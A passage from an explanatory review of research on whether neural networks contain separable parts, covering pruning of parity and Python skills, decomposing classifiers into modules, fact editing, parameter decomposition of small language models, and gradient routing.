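| 111 | 100 110 111 | 6 | 0 |

The last row is a composite task. A network can solve it by taking the parity of nine bits directly or the parity of the three simpler answers (1, 0 and 1). Both methods give 0.

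The direct way is very hard to learn because, with parity, a network that uses all the relevant bits except one still does no better than guessing. The main experiment had 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. These numbers give an idea of how much harder the composite task is, although training doesn't try the sets one after another.

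Of 40 networks trained on the four simple subtasks as well as the composite task, 27 learned the composite task within 2 × 10^9 samples, most of them within 2 × 10^8. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it in 2 × 10^9 samples. The mixed data helped even though only a fifth of its samples were composite.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks compute the simple parities in their first hidden layer and combine them in the second. Networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one, even wider ones with about the same number of weights. But 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned the composite task, and they too learned it faster from mixed data than from composite samples alone, so part of the benefit of mixed data must come from something else.

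Learning one skill can thus depend on learning others, and a network may never learn it if the training data leaves those others out. If the trained network still uses the simple skills to compute the composite answer, removing them would also remove the composite skill. The whole family might still be separable from unrelated skills. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that many narrow systems do well on narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

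### Entangled skills

For the cutting experiments, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks. Each family had three simple subtasks and their composite, and the two families used different task bits. The families did not need to share any mechanism beyond computing parities in general, so separating them should have been comparatively easy.

The researchers tried to keep the first family's composite task and remove the second family's. Pruning by ablation score quickly damaged performance on the first task as well. They then trained the pruned networks for another 1,000 steps on the first task only, which often restored its accuracy. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so the pruned networks must have kept some of the original mechanism.

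Next they pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the first task. In many networks, a little more training could then also restore some accuracy on the second task. Low accuracy just after a cut is therefore weak evidence that a skill is gone. A better test is whether the skill returns faster than a network could learn it from scratch.

The results depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a network's setup and training. Across five seeds and several network widths, some networks separated the two families of subtasks so fully that keeping one reliably destroyed the other, while in others the families stayed entangled. Some neurons had high ablation scores for subtasks from both families. Knowing the kind of data and the architecture is therefore not enough to predict whether two skills can be separated.

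### Training a network to be separable

Michaud and colleagues also found a way to make the skills separable. They trained the networks further on the task they wanted to keep and added a "group lasso" penalty on the weights:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θ_i²)

The inner sum runs over one neuron's weights, so the square root is their overall size. The outer sum adds up these sizes. Training minimises L + λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

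This penalty, R, is lower when weight is concentrated in few neurons. If one neuron has weights of 3 and 4 and another has only zeros, R is 5, but if the two neurons split the same total of squared weights, 25, equally, R is about 7.1. The penalty also pushes a neuron's weights toward zero just as strongly when they are small as when they are large, so a neuron that contributes little shrinks all the way to zero.

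After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune the networks much further without losing the first task, and they could no longer recover the second task at any level of pruning. This is a practical success, but the extra training created the separation by pushing the networks to drop the second task and gather the first into fewer neurons. The result therefore doesn't show that the original networks contained a separable part.

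### Even digits and Python code

Michaud and colleagues then compared pruning with distillation. Their first test used MNIST, with the even digits as the narrow task. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised 98.7% of all digits. They measured how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach 97% accuracy on even digits.

Pruning did better than distillation or training from scratch. The best procedure was often to prune the network straight away to roughly its final size, despite the damage, and then retrain it. Aggressive pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, while distillation and training from scratch could not. Pruning with the group lasso penalty also worked, but the results were very sensitive to the penalty's settings.

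The second test used Llama-3.2-1B, and the narrow task was predicting Python code. The predictions quickly got worse as neurons were removed, but moderate retraining on Python restored their quality. Training first with the group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly reduced its performance, and pruning without it and retraining afterwards was more efficient. For a given model size and amount of new data, pruning followed by retraining clearly beat distilling a new model from a teacher with 8 billion parameters.

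The pruned model has this advantage partly because it keeps weights from its original training on vast amounts of text, which the comparison doesn't count, while the distilled students started from random weights. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining the student substantially improved distillation, so a pretrained student might have narrowed the gap. The comparison is still useful to someone who already has a general model and wants a smaller one for a single purpose, but it isn't evidence that the Python skill occupied a separate part of the model.

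A control experiment suggests the opposite. Michaud and colleagues pruned some copies of the model by estimated score and others at random. Pruning by score gave better models at first, but the difference disappeared with retraining. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream dimensions. The copy pruned by score regained the original model's loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps of retraining, when the randomly pruned copy's loss was 1.301.

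If the model had a distinct set of Python neurons, random pruning would have destroyed about half of them, while pruning by score should have spared most. The copy pruned by score should therefore have kept its lead for much longer than it did. Retraining probably did not rebuild the whole skill from nothing, since models trained from scratch needed far more data to do equally well. Both selections of neurons seem to have preserved enough useful structure to recover from, as one would expect if the skill is spread widely over the network.

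The scores might explain part of this result. For the residual stream, they were hardly related to the true effect of removing a dimension, so both copies lost a more or less arbitrary set of dimensions. For neurons, they were reasonably accurate, but only for removing one neuron at a time. Michaud and colleagues therefore say only that there seems to be no set of Python neurons, "at least that attribution pruning identifies". Python is also a fairly broad skill, and a narrower one might be easier to find. Python files contain English comments and meaningful names, so much of what a language model has learned about ordinary text probably helps to predict them.

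Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that their greedy method is simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better. They tested the digit and Python models only on their narrow tasks, so nobody knows how much the pruned Llama models still knew about history or cooking. The experiment measured how well one can shrink a model for Python, but it didn't measure how well one can remove its other knowledge.

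It is also unclear whether a general model's breadth comes from a large collection of task-specific circuits or from a single unified algorithm. If it comes from many circuits, it should be possible to transfer the relevant ones into a small, competent specialist. If it comes from a single algorithm, Michaud and colleagues expect that it will be hard to make a specialist as strong as the general model. The random pruning result fits the single-algorithm explanation somewhat better, but it also fits a large collection of circuits that overlap in the same neurons.

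### One module for each class

Software engineers have reported much cleaner results with image classifiers. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, wanted to treat networks like computer programs, from which a developer can take one function and use it elsewhere. They divided each ten-class classifier into ten modules, each of which determines only whether an image belongs to its class.

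The method runs images of one class through the network and removes or weakens connections according to which neurons are active. A module made this way alone would output "yes" for every image, so the method restores some connections that respond to the other classes and merges the nine outputs for those classes into a single "no". None of these steps involves further gradient training. To classify an image, all ten modules run side by side, and the image is assigned to the class whose module gives the most confident "yes".

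Pan and Rajan tested 16 small networks trained on digits, letters, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. With the best version of the method, the ten modules together were on average 0.01 percentage points less accurate than the original network. The modules came from existing weights, so this looks like good evidence that the network already contained them.

But the modules were not very separate. In the networks where decomposition did not reduce accuracy, a module still had about two-thirds of the original network's connections on average. Pan and Rajan used the Jaccard index to measure how similar the modules were. The index is 0 for modules with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones, and each network's average was between 0.40 and 0.75.

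Another version of the method made the modules much more distinct in 14 of the 16 networks, reducing the index to 0.14 or less. None of these networks then classified more than 24% of images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Pan and Rajan attribute the low accuracy to the method removing or altering the connections needed to reject other classes. In the other two networks, the index stayed near 0.5, and accuracy was 96% and 84%. The modules therefore worked only where they still had much in common, though a better method might separate them without this damage.

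Reuse also worked much better within a dataset than across datasets. Two modules from the same network could tell their two classes apart about as well as a new network trained to do so. When one module came from a digit network and the other from a letter network, accuracy averaged 5.36 percentage points lower than a new network's. Combining ten digit modules with modules for the letters A and B gave 83.40% accuracy, compared with 91.45% for a network trained on all twelve classes.

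For example, the modules for the digit 1 and the letter I together got only 57.0% right, while a newly trained network got 96.3%. A digit network learns how a 1 differs from other digits but not how it differs from an I, because its training data contains no letters. What it learns about a class depends partly on the other classes in its training data, and a module taken from it has the same limitation.

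Some of the loss has another cause, which may be how the method combines the modules' outputs. Nearly half of the loss came from the ten pairs, out of a hundred, in which the digit and the letter had the same position in their lists of classes, such as 0 with A and 3 with D. The pair of 3 and D reached only 54.8%, although the two characters are not especially alike.

Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, extended the approach to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across an image. Decomposition lowered accuracy by 1.77 points, and reuse across datasets lowered it by 7.63. For such reuse, they proposed retraining the modules, which gives up part of the original idea. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) reports that recurrent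 networks can also be decomposed with very little loss of performance.

### When extraction is itself training

Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, used weight masks to find the modules. For each class, they kept only the weights with the highest mask scores, for example the top 10%. They also added a "grafting layer" after the network's output and trained it to turn the original class scores into a single yes or no. Users can then combine any of the modules without further training.

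For a digit-recognition network with one hidden layer, ten modules that each kept only 10% of the network's weights together reached 96.47% accuracy. Kingetsu and colleagues encouraged modules to share weights so that a combination of several would stay small. This reduced the portion of the network's weights that two modules together needed from 17.5% to 12.2%.

To show that the modules were separate, Kingetsu and colleagues tested each one on every class. Each test set was half images of the class being tested and half images of other classes. Modules scored above 90% on their own class and around 45% on the others. The researchers conclude that each module retains only the ability to classify a single class.

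Any good detector of one digit should score about 45% on the test for another, whatever else its weights contain. On the test for 7s, a perfect detector of 3s wrongly labels every 7 "no". It also labels everything else "no" except the 3s, so it is right on eight ninths of the half of the test that contains other digits. Its total score is 44.4%. The test confirms that the module's output detects only one digit. To find out whether the remaining weights could also recognise a 7, one would have to attach a new output layer and train it on 7s.

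It is also hard to say how much of each module was in the network before decomposition. The weights are the original ones, but training selected them and added the grafting layer. Kingetsu and colleagues mention that masks also work on random weights. Later work on convolutional networks relies more on training. In *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023), decomposition is explicitly a training process, and gradient descent adjusts both the masks and a new output section for each class.

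In *Factorizing Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Yang, Ye and Wang (2022) trained a new student network for each task and reused none of the original weights. They call these students "factor networks" and describe the method as decomposing a trained teacher network, with each factor network holding the knowledge for one task. Each student consists of a large network that all tasks share and a small one for its own task, and both learn from the correct labels and the teacher's outputs.

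To keep the small networks specialised, Yang and colleagues added an objective based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For each task, training tries to maximise

I(T; Y) + αI(X; Z) − βI(X; T)

where X is the input, Y the correct answer, Z the representation in the shared network and T the representation in the small one. The first term makes T useful for the task. The second makes the shared representation retain as much about the input as possible, and the third discourages T from retaining anything else. The constants α and β set the balance.

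Yang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by dividing the 1,000 classes into 11 groups and training a small network for each group. After assembly, the shared network and the 11 small ones reached 72.20% accuracy, compared with 71.12% for a single student distilled from the same teacher in the ordinary way. When they distilled 11 separate students without a shared network, the combined accuracy was generally below 20%. They attribute this to imbalanced data, since each student saw mostly images from outside its group and learned to give low-confidence answers.

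The method evidently produces parts that can be assembled, but it shows only that the teacher's behaviour can be divided into tasks and a new network trained for each. It could work just as well if the teacher's weights were completely entangled. The small networks also get most of their information about the image from the network they share.

### Where a fact seems to be and where to edit it

Facts are much narrower than Python or a class of images, so they might be easier to cut out. Besides overwriting facts in GPT-J, Hase and colleagues tried other edits, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, to see whether overwriting was the wrong test of causal tracing.

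One edit, "Fact Forcing", was designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. The model receives the subject with the same added noise as in tracing, and the edit must make it give the correct answer anyway. This was the only edit whose success was related to tracing results. Even so, the tracing results explained only a small part of the variation in success, and it was still better to ignore them and always edit a layer in the early to middle part of the network. The choice of layer was also a far better guide than tracing for erasing facts.

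Researchers often test a claim about where a model stores something by changing the weights or activations there, and take the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation. Hase and colleagues object that this test doesn't show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere. In GPT-J, many facts seemed to lie in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to layers 4 to 9 changed them successfully.

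An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because it may only need to add a signal that later layers use, leaving the original information where it was. This matters to anyone who wants the fact removed and not just kept out of the output. Detecting the remaining information would require a recovery test like the one in the parity experiments.

Causal tracing is only one way to locate a fact, and another method might work better for removing it. Guo and colleagues (2024), whose work Michaud and colleagues cite, explored this by applying unlearning to different components of language models, guided by research on how those models retrieve facts.

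## Can the weights be decomposed into mechanisms?

Pruning and weight masks divide a network into units chosen in advance, such as neurons or single weights, which may not correspond to its skills. Parameter decomposition is meant to find better units by writing the network's full weights as a sum of vectors called parameter components. The hope is that each component is a single mechanism, meaning one of the steps by which the network turns inputs into outputs.

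Braun and colleagues proposed the approach in January 2025 and tried it on tiny networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues had extended it to a small language model by April 2026 (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*).

### Why look in the weights?

Many attempts to divide networks into parts start from the activations. One common tool is the transcoder, a wide substitute for a feedforward layer. Researchers train it to reproduce the layer's output with only a few of its units, called latents, active at once. They then study the latents, which are often easier to interpret than the original neurons.

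Bushnaq and colleagues object that the substitute has a different mathematical form from the layer it replaces. It can carry out computations that the original architecture could not, so matching outputs do not show that the two compute them in the same way. Findings about latents are also hard to turn into changes to the model. As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out, identifying a feature in the activations does not directly reveal which weights create, use or transform it.

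A parameter component assigns a number to every weight of the original network, so the original architecture can run any combination of components as its weights. Braun and colleagues add that the weights are a natural place to look for mechanisms because training encodes everything a network learns in them.

Decomposing the weights instead of the activations can separate features that are in superposition. In the toy network that represented five features as the corners of a pentagon, deleting one feature's direction from the activations damaged the other four. But each feature has its own column of weights, which maps it into the two hidden dimensions and back out. Setting that column to zero removes the feature without changing the network's response to the other four. Braun and colleagues recovered a separate component for each feature in a network of this type.

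### Four conditions

Many sets of vectors sum to the same weights. A neuron-by-neuron list does, for example, but it is long and its parts are polysemantic. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train the components to meet four conditions:

- **Parameter faithfulness:** the components sum to the network's full weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** every subset that includes the needed components gives the same output as the full network.
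- **Simplicity:** each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Simplicity rules out treating the whole network as one component. Mechanistic faithfulness rules out a less obvious false decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe. It has one component for each training example, which produces exactly the right output for that example, plus one more component to make the sum correct. This decomposition is minimal, since each example needs a single component, but it is a lookup table and doesn't explain how the network works. It fails when some of the other examples' components are left on, because they interfere with the output.

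The same condition allows explanations to be combined. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second input, the two sets together should still give approximately the right output on each input.

The method assumes that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. This is a form of modularity, so the method can't provide neutral evidence that networks are modular. But it can fail if no small set of components reproduces the output.

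### How the method works

Early versions stored each component as a full-sized set of weights, which is expensive. The current method splits each weight matrix separately into "subcomponents":

W = U1V1ᵀ + U2V2ᵀ + … + UCVCᵀ + Δ

Each product UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of the incoming activations with V and outputs U scaled by the result. The number of subcomponents, C, may exceed the rank of W (the number of independent directions in its output), which allows for mechanisms in superposition. The remainder Δ is the part of W that the subcomponents don't capture. Training keeps Δ small, and the method always treats it as dispensable.

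A second network learns to predict the "causal importance" g of each subcomponent at each token (a word or part of a word). If g is 1, the model needs the subcomponent. If g is 0, one should be able to remove it wholly or partly without changing the output. To test the predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with g = 0 may have any strength at all. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions together to keep the output close to the original's, while a penalty pushes the importance values down.

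A rank-one subcomponent is not necessarily simple, because two unrelated mechanisms that write in the same direction add up to a single rank-one matrix. The penalty on importance does not favor separating them, so the 2026 version adds a penalty, n × log2(1 + n), that grows slightly faster than the number of uses, n. A subcomponent that matters at 1,000 tokens receives a penalty of about 9,970, while two that matter at 500 tokens each receive about 8,970 in total. Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents served two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along V or against it.

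A mechanism may also need several subcomponents in different layers, so the last step groups subcomponents that tend to matter at the same token into full components. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used this step because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually. Most of their results are therefore about subcomponents, which may be only fragments of mechanisms. They did not tune the grouping step carefully, and it can't yet group parts that work together at different positions in a text.

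### Two ways to split one matrix

Take the matrix W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and suppose that the network only ever receives multiples of two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −1). One can split W along the diagonals into

A = [[1.5, 1.5], [1.5, 1.5]] and B = [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

or by columns into

C = [[2, 0], [1, 0]] and D = [[0, 1], [0, 2]].

All four matrices have rank one, and both pairs sum to W.

| Input | Output of W | A alone | B alone | C alone | D alone |
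|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) |

On the input (1, 1), the network needs A but not B, so halving or removing B still gives (3, 3). On (1, −1), it needs B but not A. The column split needs both its parts on both inputs. For example, halving D on (1, 1) changes the output to (2.5, 2). The diagonal split is therefore better on minimality.

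This conclusion depends on the data. If the network received only (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input would need just one of C and D but both A and B. The division here comes from the inputs used to test the matrix, whereas in the earlier example of the rotated network it came from the experimenter's labels. *Weights Read and Write Features* points out that, in general, a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the weights alone do not specify which parts the model uses on its own activations. It proposes decomposing activations and weights together to address this.

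The example also shows what the rule about subsets adds. Let E = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and add both E and −E to the diagonal split, which leaves the sum unchanged. On (1, 1), A alone still gives the right answer, so a test that only removes the other three parts together would find no fault. But removing −E while keeping E changes the output to (4, 3).

### What each version repaired

In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on an input. They kept the k highest-scoring components and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. The method recovered the mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy networks whose true mechanisms were known. One was the superposition network, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such computations over several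 layers.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists the obstacles to taking the first version of the method further. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network. The method worked only for a narrow range of settings, and the user had to choose k, the number of mechanisms per input, which nobody would know for a realistic network. Gradients were also often a poor guide to what a network needs. The new version, from June 2025, replaced the full-sized components with rank-one subcomponents. Instead of using gradients and k, it learned to predict how important each subcomponent was, and it tested these predictions by removing random amounts of the supposedly unneeded parts. It worked on the same three toy networks and on two harder ones that the first version could not handle in practice. The researchers again knew the true mechanisms in every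 case.

Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the stochastic version to transformers. In a model trained on a toy task, they used it to identify induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. They also applied it to one layer of GPT-2-small, a real language model with no known list of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody had checked such decompositions against ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

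Random ablation is a lenient test. Suppose a decomposition contains 600 cancelling pairs like E and −E. If each part gets a random strength, most of the errors cancel, and the first number in the output is typically off by about 10. Keeping every E and removing every −E can put it off by 600.

The 2026 adversarial version searches for such combinations and trains the decomposition to withstand them. When testing the result, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same ablations on a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults rather than quirks of one text. Without adversarial training, the adversary could make the model's predictions worse than random by changing only parts that the method had classified as unnecessary.

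### Ten thousand subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and feedforward layers. The method allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 of these at each token. Nobody knows this model's true mechanisms, so one can judge the decomposition only by how well it meets the conditions.

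| Weights in use | Prediction loss on new text | Training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones in full, the rest at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last column shows how far through its own training the original model was when it predicted text equally well. A model that uses only the parts it supposedly needs is about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training, so by this measure a great deal is missing. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an earlier activation method reached only 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, but they caution that the two figures are comparable only if both models used their training with similar efficiency.

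The adversary did much more damage. The researchers measured the damage by the KL divergence between the model's original and ablated predictions, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. These ablations affected only parts with low importance, so the decomposition is mechanistically faithful only against a fairly weak search.

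Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to be completely robust. In a network with superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little noise, and the noise mostly averages out. An adversary can keep the inactive mechanisms whose noise pushes one way and remove those whose noise pushes the other, which would make even a correct decomposition fail. This is a good reason not to require complete robustness, but the researchers haven't settled how much is enough, so it is hard to say whether any particular decomposition passes.

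The explanation also relies on the network that predicts importance. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The subcomponents stay fixed, but the short list of those in use at each token comes from this network, which nobody has interpreted.

### Transcoders on equal terms

Four of the paper's eight authors, including all its core contributors, work at Goodfire, the company that develops the method. The team also trained the competing transcoders itself. The team replaced all four feedforward layers at once and measured the increase in loss against the number of active parts. The decomposition beat transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, under three ways of counting active parts.

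However, the decomposition was trained on the model's final predictions, which are also what the test measures. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same objective, the decomposition's general advantage disappeared. In one test, transcoders with 16 active latents per layer increased the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition.

Those transcoders did well only when the test resembled their training. Some had been trained only on the original model's activations, and when they received one another's slightly wrong outputs instead, the loss increased by about 2.9 to 3.5. The decomposition increased the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the set-ups. Transcoders apparently learn to compensate for particular errors, as Bushnaq and colleagues suspected. The decomposition had an advantage in this test because random ablation had already exposed it to many partly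 altered networks.

Its subcomponents were not noticeably easier to interpret than ordinary transcoder latents. The researchers tested this by having a language model pick out the text that did not belong with others that activate the same subcomponent or latent. The subcomponents scored about as well as the latents, and only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

### Does it find the same parts each time?

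Activation methods often split one broad feature into several narrow ones when given a larger dictionary, so the number of "parts" they find depends partly on how many the researcher allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, and about 6,500 to 7,000 were active in every run. This count uses a stricter definition of "active" than the one that gives 10,000. The number of active transcoder latents, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the number allowed.

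They also looked for individual features that had split. In the smaller set of per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of latents had more than one close match in a set eight times larger. Only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match when capacity grew by the same factor. This second comparison is weaker evidence than the steady total, because subcomponents from different runs resemble each other less in general, and a subcomponent with few matches of any kind will seldom have two.

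Bushnaq and colleagues measured the resemblance by repeating the decomposition with five random seeds and matching each direction with the most similar one in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.48 for the U directions and 0.52 for the V directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was only 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type, but those trained on the final predictions scored slightly lower than the decomposition.

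So the method finds something that depends on the model, but not a unique list of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct list, only a space of equally good ones. They also concede that calling the components a network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. Their results don't prove that they do. If several decompositions are equally faithful, "the mechanism for closing brackets" might be a useful description without being an object that everyone would find.

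### Across attention heads

The decomposition is most useful in attention layers, where researchers usually treat each head as a unit, as Merullo and colleagues did. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model attends to the previous token. One head in the second layer does this most strongly, but other heads do it too. The researchers traced the behaviour to a pair of subcomponents that both have weight in several heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other subcomponent of the same matrix had no visible effect on this pattern.

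The ablation is the main evidence. Showing that the subcomponents have weight in several heads would not have been enough, because the method allows every attention subcomponent to span all the heads in its layer. However, the ablation comes from a layer with far fewer subcomponents in use than the others (848, compared with 1,943 to 3,709), and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the layer's decomposition is "somewhat pathological".

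### Six parts or a hundred and fifty?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction and found that six were enough. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost". With only these six, the probability rose to 0.895.

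An adversary brought that probability below 0.0005 by choosing which of the remaining subcomponents to leave on. The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they can't suppress the many other computations that favour different words. When the researchers required the circuit to resist the adversary, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that much of the research on subnetworks, including the work on weight masks by Csordás and colleagues, has the same weakness. A mask shows that some weights suffice when all the others are zero, but in the intact network the others are not zero. This is a reason to doubt that a small mask includes every weight a task involves. It does not undermine the double-addition result, which depended on what the network could still do after losing the masked weights.

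The larger circuit also gives some evidence of reuse. The circuit for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", had 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the princess circuit, 95 also appeared in this one at the same positions, including those that respond to "lost" but not those that carry femaleness.

### Changing the model by hand

If a subcomponent is a real mechanism, changing what it writes should change the model in a predictable way. For one such edit, Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its U direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. Their introduction describes this as a rewrite of "emotion predictions", though the edit concerns only emoticons.

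The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples to do the same thing beat the manual edit, with fewer side effects both near emoticons and in text generally. An adapter trained on 10 examples did better than the manual edit near emoticons but worse in text generally. The researchers had chosen this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. The experiment shows that reading the weights can sometimes be enough to make an edit, but not that it is the best way to make one.

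Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, obtained cleaner edits with a variant that needs less compute. It decomposes only the mechanisms active on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in the remainder. They applied it to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, and targeted two lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The model had memorised both abbreviations, which programmers conventionally use for these libraries. Removing the relevant subcomponents erased either abbreviation with almost no effect on other text. Swapping the U directions between two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np".

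The exchange is the more impressive result, because the decomposition is not trained to allow it and Vigouroux and Sharkey tried it only on these two pairs. But these are short memorised sequences, which the researchers call a relatively easy target. In Michaud and colleagues' parity networks, low accuracy just after a cut did not prove that a skill was gone, and it does not prove that here either. A network may also have redundant mechanisms for one task, and the decomposition could miss some of them.

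A broader skill was easier to isolate than to remove. In the four-layer model from the April paper, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model with only these subcomponents predicted CSS much as the original did, but was far worse at predicting English and other programming languages. They could not remove CSS by deleting all 1,638, because the model also uses many of them for other text. Deleting individual subcomponents specific to CSS, such as one for indentation, made the model worse at CSS without affecting other languages.

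This agrees with Michaud and colleagues' finding that no separate set of neurons seemed to hold the Python skill. A better choice of units makes it possible to tell which parts are shared, but those parts remain shared.

Sharkey is also an author of the three main papers on the method, so most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Christensen and Riggs tested the stochastic version, not the adversarial one. *Weights Read and Write Features* presents a rival method and uses it to recover weight-level mechanisms for choosing the right name. Merullo and colleagues traced a circuit of attention heads for the same task. Comparing the rival method with the original on one model would help check whether either finds parts that do not depend on the method used.

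Both language models are also tiny by current standards. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that larger models may bring unforeseen problems, and fully decomposing a frontier model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude.

Exchanging "np" and "pd" within one model is the closest these experiments come to moving a piece of knowledge. Neither team put a component into a different network. A subcomponent reads and writes along directions in its own model's activations, so anyone transferring it would first have to find the corresponding directions in the receiving model.

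## Can separable parts be trained in?

One can train a network to develop separable parts, rather than look for them in a finished network. Michaud and colleagues did this on a small scale with their group lasso penalty. As in that experiment, success shows that a network can have such parts and still do its task, but it is not evidence that ordinary networks have them. Any loss of performance gives a rough idea of what ordinary networks gain by sharing.

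### Separate wiring is not enough

One option is to build the division into the network's wiring. In Béna and Goodman's early two-module networks, the modules hardly specialised until almost no connections ran between them. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), they repeated the experiment with 25 neurons per module and asked what else specialisation depends on. Each module again saw one handwritten digit and needed only one bit of information about the other module's digit.

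They froze the trained network and measured in three ways how strongly each module was linked to each digit:

- **Probing:** train a new classifier to read the digit from that module alone.
- **Ablation:** train a classifier to read the digit from both modules, then switch one module off and measure the loss of accuracy.
- **Correlation:** keep the digit the same, vary the other one, and measure how similar the module's activations remain.

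Each measure gives a score M(m, k) for module m and digit k, scaled so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. The specialisation of the whole network is

F = ½ |(M(1,1) − M(1,2)) − (M(2,1) − M(2,2))|

If each module scores 1 on its own digit and 0 on the other, F is 1. If each scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.8 on the other, F is only 0.1, even though both modules score well on their own digits.

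Specialisation was weak on all three measures even when the modularity of the wiring, Q, was above 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5). At Q = 0.4, about 69 of the 625 possible connections run in each direction between the modules, far more than are needed to send one bit. Nothing in the training discourages the modules from using the spare connections to exchange all their other information about their digits.

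The modules specialised more when they had few neurons or few connections between them, although removing connections lowered accuracy. When both modules saw both digits, they divided the work only if each was too small to recognise both digits alone. Specialisation disappeared if the two digits were usually the same, since recognising one digit then reveals much about the other.

Specialisation also changed while the network processed an input. When one digit appeared first, the module for the other digit began to specialise in the visible one. A module's function can therefore depend on when it is tested.

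*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes a similar result for a memory task with two independent channels. The networks mixed the channels unless training also minimised the information shared between two groups of neurons.

### Choosing which weights learn from which data

A more direct method is gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use to control which weights learn from which examples. It leaves the network's computation unchanged and alters only the gradients that update the weights. At chosen places in the network, it replaces an activation a with

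x = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. Whatever the mask m is, x equals a, so the output stays the same. If m is 1, the example updates the weights that produced a. If m is 0, it can't update them by this path.

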